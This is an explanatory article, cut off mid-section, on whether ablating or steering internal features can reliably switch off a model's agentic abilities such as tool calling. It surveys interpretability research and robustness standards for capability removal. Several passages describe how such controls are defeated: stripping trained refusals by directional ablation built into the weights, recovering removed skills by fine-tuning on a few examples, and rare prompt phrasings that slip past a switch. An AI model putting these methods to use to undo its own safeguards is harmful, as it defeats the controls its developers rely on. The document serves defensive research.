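# Can Ablating Internal Features Reliably Switch Off an AI Model's Agentic Capabilities?

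## What an ablation switch is and what it would have to guarantee

An ablation switch is an edit to an AI model's internal activity that turns one of the model's abilities off in one deployment and leaves it on in another. Ablating part of a network means removing that part's contribution while the rest of the network keeps running. The abilities in question are agentic capabilities, which let a model act on the world or on people, such as by calling a search engine, getting code executed or persuading someone.

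Developers could use an ablation switch to control which customers get which abilities. The same knowledge can help one customer defend a computer system and another attack it, and a developer with a single model has to serve both customers or neither. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) apply the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each user only the permissions that the task requires. Each deployment would have a capability profile, a list of the abilities that stay on. The cleanest way to produce the profiles is to train a separate model for each, on data that leaves out the unwanted subjects. But ten profiles then take ten training runs, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. An ablation switch is meant to give much the same result from one set of weights, the numbers that training fixes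 and that determine how the model behaves. For this to work, the ability has to sit in some part of the network's activity that a developer can find and remove without removing much else.

### A question, a model and a search tool

Suppose a user asks Qwen3-4B, a small language model with public weights, what sport Miroslav Milutinović plays. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) studies when five models call a search tool and when they answer from memory, using questions like this one about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get very few views.

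The model only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The harness, which is ordinary software, does everything else. It lists the available tools in the prompt, parses the model's output and executes any call it finds. Chen and colleagues' harness lists a web search, a calculator and a Python interpreter, each with a name, its arguments and a one-line description. In the Qwen3 models, a call opens with a special token used only for that purpose. For a search, the tool's name and a query follow, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. If the reply opens with an ordinary word instead, the model usually answers from memory, and its answers to questions this obscure are mostly wrong. Some calls begin in the middle of a reply, but to a good approximation, whether the model searches depends on the probability of the special token at the start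 of the reply.

The model computes that probability from a long sum. A transformer, the design behind these language models, turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers and sends it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, which is how the tool list and the name "Milutinović" affect the last position of the prompt, where the reply begins. In Qwen2.5-3B, an older relative of the model in the example, the stream has 2,048 dimensions and passes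 through 36 layers. An edit to the stream at one layer changes the input of every later layer, and those layers can add back what the edit removed.

The individual numbers in such a vector mean very little on their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in this space. A feature is a pattern of activity that tracks one identifiable thing, and its strength is how far the vector extends along the feature's direction. In the running example, one would hope to find a direction v along which the vector extends further whenever a search call is coming. The paper's second hypothesis, superposition, is that a network holds more features than the stream has dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular.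 Removing the vector's component along one direction would therefore slightly weaken every other feature whose direction partly aligns with it. This is one source of collateral damage, the loss of abilities that the switch was meant to leave alone.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual instrument for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a small two-layer network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

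x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,  with fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its activity on this token, and training sets the vectors wᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and the constant b. The training objective penalises reconstruction error and total feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each token's activations from few features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

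A crosscoder extends the idea to several layers or several models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note, introduced the method. When it compares two models, the crosscoder computes one set of feature activities from both but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one model, that model lacks the feature. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Qwen2.5-3B and a copy trained with reinforcement learning to call tools. One version of its crosscoder reserved part of the feature dictionary for each model, so the features in the trained copy's part are natural candidates for the mechanism behind tool calling.

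### Four ways to edit the stream

Let h be the residual stream at one layer and one token, and h′ the same vector after the edit. With a dictionary in hand, the direct approach is to subtract what the suspect features contribute:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The sum includes only the chosen features. Shportko and colleagues use a more general form, h′ = h + Σ (α − 1) fᵢ dᵢ, in which α = 1 changes nothing, α = 0 gives the subtraction above and a large α amplifies the features. Subtraction has no effect on tokens where the features are inactive. It also doesn't remove anything the dictionary failed to capture, which was up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet, and some of the capability could be in that remainder.

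Directional ablation needs no dictionary, just one direction v of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·v) v

The number h·v is the component of h along v. Taking the same product after the edit gives h′·v = h·v − h·v = 0, so the component is gone on every token, whatever its value was before. Steering adds a fixed multiple of a direction, positive to promote a behaviour and negative to suppress it:

h′ = h + αv

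Clamping sets the component to a chosen number c:

h′ = h + (c − h·v) v

Directional ablation is the case c = 0. Clamping a dictionary feature works the same way, with h′ = h + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ, and setting c = 0 gives feature subtraction.

In a toy example, the component along v is −3 for a question the model would answer from memory and −1 for a question on which it is close to searching. Steering with α = −2 moves these values to −5 and −3, which preserves the difference between the questions. Clamping at −4 sets both to −4 and erases the difference. Directional ablation sets both to 0, which is higher than either started, so it increases tool use if a higher component means more tool calls. Chen and colleagues tried directional ablation on two models, and both called tools more often. Zero is a natural origin for the vector space, but it need not be the value at which a behaviour is off. The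 term ablation switch, as used here, therefore also covers negative steering and low clamps.

It also matters where the edit is made. A provider can apply any of the four formulas in the code that runs the model, without changing the weights. Directional ablation can also be built into the weights themselves. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, do this by replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, and the table of token vectors, with a version whose output has no component along the chosen direction. For a single direction, this amounts to W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W. They use it as an attack, to remove a model's trained refusals. Feature subtraction can't be built into the weights this way because the activity fᵢ depends on the autoencoder's nonlinear step, so the autoencoder has to run alongside the model.

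### Not calling a tool and not being able to

Psychologists who build tests have long distinguished what a person can do from what the person tends to do, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI models in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of a capability is never worse. In the standard model, the probability of success on a task of difficulty b rises steadily with ability θ, as σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. A propensity is a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, and success requires it to fall within a band. They model this with a product of two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) σ(a(b₂ − θ)), scaled so that the peak equals 1. Here θ is the propensity, and the probability of success falls when θ is below b₁ or above b₂. Readiness to call a search tool fits this description well, because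 too little of it produces confident wrong answers and too much wastes time and money.

The distinction between capability and tendency matters because a lack of either can produce a low score on a behavioural test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with strong communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which will probably do badly on persuasion tasks. An evaluator who looked only at the score might conclude that the system cannot persuade. Templeton and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in interpreting features. A feature for deception may reflect that a model has information about lies, which doesn't mean that the model can lie or that it does.

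Chen and colleagues' direction is a propensity direction by construction. They ranked prompts by the log-probability of the token that opens a tool call, averaged the residual stream over the top-ranked prompts and over the bottom-ranked ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Shifting the stream toward the bottom average makes the opening token improbable. But a search call also requires choosing a tool and writing a sensible query. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered the choice of tool with separate directions, and Chen and colleagues found that their edit changed whether the model made a call but mostly didn't change which tool it chose. So a model that has stopped calling tools may still write a good query when someone asks in plain words what to type into a search engine.

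Steering is also reversible. Subtracting 2v from every vector shifts the vectors but preserves their information, and adding 2v restores the original model. A later layer, or a small amount of further training, could add the constant back. Directional ablation does destroy information at the point where it acts, though copies of that information may remain along other directions or enter the stream later.

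Propensity edits can still be useful. A company that wants fewer needless searches from cooperative users has no reason to care whether the ability survives. But if it wants to deny the ability to someone who is looking for it, it has to test by elicitation, which means trying hard to bring the ability out through prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). As part of their scoring, Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on a fixed sample of the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, to see whether the capability is absent or merely suppressed.

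### Three deployments

How much elicitation a switch has to survive depends on what an outsider can reach.

| Deployment | The provider controls | An outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Weights, the code that runs them, sometimes the harness | Prompts; often the tool list and the harness |
| Hosted with customer fine-tuning | The same, and the training procedure | All of the above, and the examples that update the weights |
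| Released weights | Nothing after release | Everything |

In a hosted deployment, the provider can apply the edit on every forward pass. Users can't change the edit, so they can attack it only through text. At least one public service has used a model with an internal edit. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a research demo that was online for 24 hours in May 2024, was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

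Offering fine-tuning makes the edit easier to get around, even though the customer sees no weights and the provider can screen the training examples and keep the edit in place afterwards. Training adjusts the weights to produce the outputs in the examples by any available route, so if the edit blocks one direction, training can strengthen another. Even if the provider leaves the edit on throughout, it may end up blocking a route that the network no longer uses.

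With released weights, an edit in the running code gives no protection, because the recipient can leave that code out. The edit has to be in the weights, which the recipient can then modify. Proud and Fram assume this kind of attacker, one with full access who fine-tunes the model or ablates directions in it. They concede that no edit can make recovery impossible, because somebody with enough computing power can train a model from scratch. An edit can only make recovery harder, and how much harder has to be measured. Where Proud and Fram had stopped a model from programming without exceeding their limits on damage, fine-tuning on as few as eight examples recovered at least half of the lost performance.

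### Leaving the tool off the list

A provider that runs the harness can stop searches much more simply, by dropping the search tool from the list and refusing to execute calls to it. The model may still write a correct call, but nothing will execute it. The same method stops the model from running code or sending e-mail. Neither rewording the prompt nor fine-tuning the model gets around this, because execution happens outside the model. The model's other abilities stay as they were. A Python interpreter with network access can do the work of a missing search or e-mail tool, so the provider also needs to sandbox the interpreter more tightly. Where the provider controls execution, an internal switch is therefore the weaker safeguard, and it is hard to see why anyone would rely on it alone.

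An internal switch would be useful when someone other than the provider executes the model's output, because the provider can't then block an action by withholding tools. Many customers of a hosted model bring their own harness, and a programmer can paste a script into a terminal by hand. When weights are released, every recipient controls execution. Persuasion requires only that a person read the text, so there is no execution step for the provider to block.

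These cases also change what the switch has to remove. A recipient who writes the harness can make it accept tool requests in any format or extract a program from ordinary prose, so suppressing the token that opens a tool call achieves very little. The switch would have to remove the underlying skill, such as writing a program that works. This is harder to remove than the decision to call a tool, and such skills tend to share mechanisms with skills the developer wants to keep.

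### The standard

Proud and Fram state what a successful removal would have to achieve as a pair of inequalities. Write θ₀ for the original weights and θ for the weights after the edit:

ΔU(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, over all attacks a in A(B) and all formats f in F

The upper line limits collateral damage by requiring that ΔU, the loss on the abilities that should survive, not exceed a bound ε. In their attempts to remove the programming language Perl from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, Proud and Fram allowed the share of solved problems to fall by less than 0.10 in each of Python and Bash, and the error on general text to rise by less than 0.05 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of that error. In the lower line, A(B) is the set of attacks within a budget B, F is the set of ways to pose the question (open answer, multiple choice, yes or no), and M_f is the score on the target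 capability in format f. The highest M_f across these attacks and formats has to stay below a threshold τ. Each line is trivial to satisfy without the other, since an unedited model passes the upper line and a model reduced to gibberish passes the lower.

The term "cast" means rounding the weights to the number format of the model that people use. Training usually keeps weights at 32 bits, but developers often release and serve models in a 16-bit format called bf16, and the conversion can erase a change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight. A small edit can therefore look effective in the training copy and be partly missing from the served one. Small changes made by an attack can be lost in the same way, so a test at the wrong precision may overstate or understate how reliable the switch is.

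Proud and Fram wrote the standard for released weights, but it also fits the other deployments, with a smaller set of attacks. For a hosted model, A(B) contains prompts and conversations, and B might count queries or hours of effort. If customers can fine-tune the model, A(B) also includes training runs on up to some number of examples. If the edit is in the code that runs the model, θ has to stand for the whole served system. The score M_f depends on the capability. It could be the share of programs that pass their tests, or the share of questions for which a tester can extract a usable search query by any means.

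An average over ordinary prompts cannot establish the lower inequality, however large the sample. Suppose one phrasing in two hundred still triggers the search call every time. The switch would work on 99.5 per cent of randomly sampled traffic but always fail for someone who had found that phrasing. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately and share the ones that work. Proud and Fram found a similar gap between question formats. Two of their models refused all 159 questions in a geography test, a perfect score by the obvious measure. When asked yes-or-no questions about a list of candidate answers that included the correct one, the same models identified it about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the unedited model. An average over prompts also cannot measure resistance to fine-tuning attacks, because they change the model's weights.

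Averages are more defensible for the upper inequality, because ordinary users are not searching for the one question on which the edit did harm. But a single average over all retained abilities can hide severe damage to one ability closely related to the ablated one, so Python and Bash have separate limits.

Nobody can run every attack in A(B), so the highest score a tester observes is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A single attack that raises the score above τ shows that the switch fails, while a search that finds no such attack supports the switch only against the attacks it tried. Where Proud and Fram failed to recover a capability, they limit that finding to the budgets and question formats they tested.

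## Finding the features behind a capability

To build a switch that meets this standard, a developer must first find the features to ablate. This is easier with two copies of the model, one from before and one from after the training that produced the capability. Shportko and colleagues used copies of Qwen2.5-3B from before and after training with ToolRL, a reinforcement-learning method for structured tool calls. They trained crosscoders on the activations of both models, using 40,000 general web texts and 40,000 tool-use examples.

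### Comparing a model before and after tool training

If the dictionary has 8,192 features and a tenth of them are reserved for each model, 819 features can write only to the trained copy's residual stream, 819 only to the base model's, and the other 6,554 to both. Training enforces the split by blocking any update that would give a reserved feature a direction in the wrong model. On each token, the crosscoder keeps the 45, 90 or 160 most active features, depending on the version, and sets the rest to zero.

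A feature that belongs only to the trained copy need not have anything to do with tools, since reinforcement learning can change a model in other ways too. Shportko and colleagues therefore ranked the features by Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages against the spread around them:

Cohen's d = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activity on tool-use text, and m₂ and s₂ are the same quantities for general text. A candidate also had to be active at least 30 per cent of the time on tool-use text and at most 10 per cent on general text. A score above about 5 means little more than that the feature separates the two kinds of text cleanly, because a feature that is almost inactive on general text has almost no spread there.

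The study trained 48 crosscoders, 36 with reserved features and 12 without, and varied the dictionary size and the number of active features. It then replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and tested the model on 100 new prompts. A response counted as correct if the name of the tool it called was on the prompt's list, whether or not the tool suited the request. Reconstruction alone, with no feature edited, raised the trained copy's average score from 19 to 50.1 per cent. Shportko and colleagues suggest that dropping the weaker features may remove noise. Because reconstruction alone can change a model's behaviour, a developer who ablates a feature inside a reconstruction has to compare the result with the same reconstruction with the feature left in, or else subtract the feature from the original activations.

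### What amplifying one feature showed

At layer 13, Shportko and colleagues increased the activity of one feature reserved for the trained copy 32-fold, and correct tool calls rose by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 82). This was the best of many settings, and they did not repeat it on fresh prompts, so the true gain is probably smaller. But it is unlikely to be zero, because amplifying a single feature also raised correct calls by at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers they tried.

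The feature responds to the formatting around tool calls, such as the markers that open a call or a response. In one of the study's examples, the prompt listed seven small utilities for lists and strings but contained no clear request, and the unsteered model asked what the user wanted. With the feature amplified, the model made up a request to split five numbers into chunks of two, then called the right tool with valid arguments. The study scored this as an improvement. The example is good evidence that the feature promotes tool calls, but rather weak evidence that it has much to do with using tools well.

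Amplifying a feature also tests something different from removing it. A multiplier of 32 adds 31 times the feature's ordinary contribution to the stream, while ablation subtracts that contribution once. Enough amplification can produce a behaviour that the network normally produces through another mechanism. The feature is then not necessary for the behaviour, and ablating it would change very little. Shportko and colleagues propose suppressing unwanted behaviour by clamping features to zero, but they did not test this. They also describe their results as a change in propensity, because they did not measure how well the base model could call tools with the best possible prompt.

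Their other measurements suggest that ablating the reserved features might not be enough. Amplifying 38 features from the part of the dictionary shared by both models gained 62.5 points, nearly as much as amplifying the single reserved feature. The unmodified base model also improved when its activations passed through the crosscoder, from 0 to 6.8 per cent on average. It named suitable tools in ordinary prose but never produced the format of a tool call. Shportko and colleagues conclude that part of the ability to select a tool lies in the shared features, while the mechanism for producing the exact format is specific to the trained copy. When they penalised activity in the reserved features, the trained copy gained less from reconstruction, which they take as a sign that some of the tool-related signal had moved into the shared features.

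Ablating only the reserved features might therefore remove the call format but leave much of the model's ability to choose a tool intact. A customer with a custom harness could manage without the call format. Ablating the common features as well would remove more of the ability, but it would probably also do more collateral damage, because the base model uses those features too.

### Features that predict and features that drive

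Ranking features by a measure like Cohen's d finds those whose activity correlates with a behaviour, but these features may not influence it. For example, a prompt that offers tools usually contains braces, argument names and numbers. Features that respond to these will predict tool calls quite well, because the same prompt activates the features and leads the model to call a tool. If no later layer uses a feature's activity to decide whether to call a tool, removing the feature won't change that decision.

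In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether an agent's next step required a tool. Each probe used sparse-autoencoder features from just before that step. On recorded agent runs from an NVIDIA dataset, the probe was right 75.3 per cent of the time for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4 per cent of the time for Google's Gemma 3 27B. According to automatically generated labels, the most useful features relate to numbers, punctuation, measurements and legal language. These features seem to reflect the kinds of request that require tools more than a decision to use one.

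The probe's predictions also differed from the model's behaviour. In a replay of 760 agent runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2 per cent of the steps that needed one. In about three quarters of those failures, the probe detected from the model's activations that a tool was needed.

Tatsat and Shater then set the most important features to zero and reran the probe on ten steps for each model. Removing 10 features flipped 4 of the probe's 10 decisions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 flipped only 1 of 10 for Gemma. They never put the edited features back into the network, so, as they point out, the experiment measures how much the probe depends on those features. It doesn't show that tool use is concentrated in GPT-OSS and spread out in Gemma. The Gemma probe also used 2,000 features and the GPT-OSS probe only 200, which by itself would make the Gemma probe's decisions harder to flip.

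To learn what the model uses, an experimenter has to put the edited activity back and let the later layers run. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a different behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements incorrectly, with "True" or "False", and started from a known probe direction w that separates true statements from false ones. Removing that whole direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1 per cent of the model's answers, so the direction does influence behaviour. They wanted to know which of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder carry the influence, and they ranked the features in two ways:

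alignment with the probe: |w·dᵢ|

sensitivity of the answer: the average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M = logit(True) − logit(False)

A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities, so M is positive when "True" gets the higher score. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted 16 features at a time from the stream and measured the model's answers and the probe's output.

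| Features removed (16 in each case) | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output more than three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but it flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain this, since removing the aligned features took more than twice as much out of the stream. The gap grew when more features were removed. Removing 54 features high in both rankings flipped 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1 per cent for random ones.

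A first-order approximation helps explain why neither ranking works well alone. For a small edit, removing feature i changes M by roughly −fᵢ · ∂M/∂fᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's activation. The slope ∂M/∂fᵢ therefore has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, and alignment with a probe includes neither the slope nor the activation. Choosing features by alignment and activation together worked best, so probes can be a useful starting point if the ranking also accounts for how strongly each feature fires.

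Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, because a damaged model changes its answers too. But the edit gave only crude control. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The edit made the model say "False" more often but did not restore honest answers. The contrast was also smaller when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, with 12.2 per cent of answers flipped, against 8.5 per cent for features that only the probe ranked highly. The main experiments cover a single layer of one model.

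Ablating extra features as a precaution can make the switch weaker. The share of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent at 96 features, then fell to 10 per cent at 126 because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

Ranking by selectivity has a similar problem. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some features were highly selective, meaning they were far more active when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the distractor. Among the ten strongest candidates, the two most selective had the smallest effects when ablated, and the correlation between selectivity and effect across all ten was −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation of that size would arise by chance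 almost one time in ten, so the result doesn't establish that more selective features have smaller effects, but it does make selectivity hard to defend as a substitute for ablation.

Munigety also found that removing 15 of these features at once left 98 per cent of the answers correct. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because each feature responds mainly to one name, so a given prompt probably lost only one or two that mattered. It is more troubling that, with a different sentence pattern, the average effect of ablating one feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, even though the features stayed active. Features that pass a causal test on one kind of prompt therefore still need to be tested on others.

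### Matched random controls

Removing almost anything from a network disturbs it a little, so a drop in performance has to be compared with a control. Shportko and colleagues compared their amplified feature with features reserved for the base model, which had exactly zero effect. Those features have no direction in the trained copy by construction, so the result confirms that the software works but provides no baseline for the size of the effect. Tiwari and colleagues used random features, which are a better control. But most features in a large dictionary are inactive on most tokens, and subtracting an inactive feature does nothing, so removing a set of active features will nearly always have a larger effect than removing a set of mostly inactive ones, whatever the features do.

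Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, dealt with this by matching the controls on activity. They worked with Gemma-2-2B and with tasks that the model has to learn from the prompt. In one of them, the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with arbitrary labels, for example "produce" and "smell" with the label "find". The model then sees a string of unrelated words that includes one of the sets and has to give its label. Their procedure had four steps:

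1. They kept only examples that the unedited model answered correctly.
2. They selected the features that were active at the end of the prompt in at least 90 per cent of the examples, and consistently so across different sets of words and labels.
3. They subtracted all the selected features at the last token of the prompt, left the dictionary's reconstruction error in place, and measured accuracy.
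4. They repeated the ablation 20 times with the same number of other features, chosen to be active about as often and about as strongly.

For the labelling task, the second step selected nine of about 65,000 features. Ablating them cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating the matched controls left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average. The 100 per cent results from the first step and doesn't mean the model is perfect at the task. The comparison is still convincing, because the two ablations differ in little except which features they target. Hoang and colleagues ran the same test on four tasks with three kinds of sparse autoencoder, and ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls in all twelve cases.

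The size of the effect varied widely. With another type of autoencoder on the same layer, the same labelling task yielded 25 features, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 76.5 per cent. On a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt, ablating that autoencoder's five features lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points, compared with 1.7 for the controls. A weak result like this could mean that the capability is spread out, or just that the dictionary divides it up badly.

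Matched controls also can't show that an ablation is selective, because they measure only the target task. Hoang and colleagues report how much the feature sets for different tasks overlap. In the dictionary with the striking result, their figures imply that four of the five features for copying are also among the nine for labelling, so removing the nine would very likely damage copying. Switching off tool use could cause similar damage. To search for Miroslav Milutinović's sport, the model has to copy his name from the question into the query, and features that support copying will serve many tasks that the developer wants to keep. A full check of a candidate set therefore also has to measure performance on related tasks that the ablation should leave intact.

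Even a feature with a real causal role may not have a consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues removed single features in many contexts and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. The changes rarely lined up along one direction, and they were mostly scattered for features involved in copying or applying a rule from the prompt. This is expected if the feature supports an operation whose output depends on the prompt. A successful ablation on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the same ablation will work on another.

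### Whether another dictionary would give the same features

A sparse autoencoder's weights are initialized randomly, so retraining it with a different seed gives a different dictionary. If the second dictionary leads to different features for the same capability, the features found first may reflect the randomness of training more than the structure of the model.

Earlier work compared dictionaries by checking whether their features point in similar directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what happens when the features are removed. For each feature in one dictionary, Li took the best match by direction in another, ablated each of the two separately, and measured the changes δ and δ′ in the network's output on the same images:

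ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original change. Across three settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of the pairs passed. Almost none passed in the controls. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. So the matches capture something real about the network, but in the worst setting seven features in eight had no counterpart with nearly the same effect. When a feature had to carry over to all four of the other dictionaries, the shares fell to 8, 33 and 57 per cent.

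Li tested whether the second dictionary had split a feature into several pieces by fitting a weighted sum of all that dictionary's features to the original feature, but this resolved very few of the failures. Settings with fewer active features per token did better, with 76 in the best setting and 552 in the worst, although they also differed in other ways.

These results come from DINOv2 and SigLIP, networks that turn images into vectors. They generate no text and call no tools, so there was no behaviour to switch off, and Li measured changes in the output vectors instead. The percentages therefore can't be applied to language models, but the same test can be used on them, and there is at least a hint that they have the same problem. Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders with different sizes and settings on the same two language models, and the gain from reconstruction ranged from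 7 to 64 points.

An unstable dictionary doesn't make a switch impossible. The developer needs only one dictionary to run it, and a feature that appears in only one dictionary can still block a behaviour. The difficulty is with completeness. If a second seed turns up other features that drive the same capability, the first list left something out. Running the whole search with several seeds and comparing the effects of the resulting ablations would be a sensible precaution. Li also offers a cheaper screen, which needs no run of the later layers. It compares what two features add at the edited layer:

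layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activity patterns, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is near zero only when all three are near 1. With the same cut-off of 0.25, this rule mispredicted at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

### How cleanly networks are organised

The dependence on seeds would disappear if the network's own neurons were good enough units, because they come with the model and are the same for every researcher. Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Most researchers turned to learned dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they attributed to superposition.

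In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. According to Cammarata, ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in large language models are also easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, supports this hypothesis with evidence that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely.

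Independent work supports part of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a single neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron, which serves the same purpose as a crosscoder but needs no dictionary. It found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired in pretraining. If tool training works the same way, that would help explain why Shportko and colleagues found so much of the ability in features common to both models.

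But a network can be hard to edit even when its parts are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Larger models may be harder still to edit. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, although the share fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent.

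Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes it at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had long been to fully understand networks' mechanisms. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and to monitor reasoning that models no longer write down. These reasons don't imply that networks are too tangled to understand.

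To switch off a capability reliably, a developer needs a nearly complete account of how the model produces it, though not of the whole model, because an attacker may find any route to the capability that the developer misses. If Cammarata is right, the parts of each route will be easier to recognise, but there may still be a great many of them. Even a complete list wouldn't guarantee that the capability stays removed after fine-tuning.

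## Suppressing tool calls

A developer who only wants to stop tool calls may not need a complete list of the features that produce them. The decision to call has to reach the position where the reply begins, and an edit there can act on the features' combined effect. Several groups tested such edits in 2026, mostly using directions computed from average activations rather than dictionary features. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether an ablation switch can work, because the groups suppressed calls and counted those that remained. Shportko and colleagues, by contrast, amplified their crosscoder feature but never ablated it.

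### Steering five models to a call rate of zero

Chen and colleagues steered with a direction v, the difference between average activations on prompts likely and unlikely to make the model open a tool call. They computed it from a few thousand questions, split equally among obscure facts, school arithmetic, and puzzles about words and dates to suit the three tools in their harness. They ranked the questions within each type by how likely they were to open a call, and compared the top and bottom 10 per cent. If they had ranked all the questions together, the top group might have been mostly arithmetic, and v would have separated arithmetic from trivia as much as calling from not calling. They computed a separate direction for each model, chose the layer using held-out questions, and added αv at every token.

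The test used 600 questions and a system prompt that permits tool use without requiring it. Without steering, call rates ranged from 0.07 for Qwen3-4B to 0.83 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that uses only part of its weights on each token. Steering at α = −2 reduced the rate to 0.00 in all five models. The result is most impressive for Qwen3-30B-A3B because steering eliminated about 500 calls, while Qwen3-4B made only about 40 without steering. The models may still make occasional calls, since even if a model made none in 600 questions, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate would be about 0.5 per cent.

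Developers can't always make suppression more reliable by strengthening the edit. On Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues measured the edit's effect at every layer for strengths up to 4 in both directions. Before layer 7, it did almost nothing. At layer 22, where they applied it in the main experiments, suppression grew steadily with strength. At layer 27, α = −2 lowered the log-probability of the opening token by 11.6 nats, which divides its probability by about 110,000, but α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9 nats, a factor of about 50. Chen and colleagues think that the model makes the decision around layers 21 to 24, and that later edits increasingly disturb the output stage instead.

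### Why zero is not neutral

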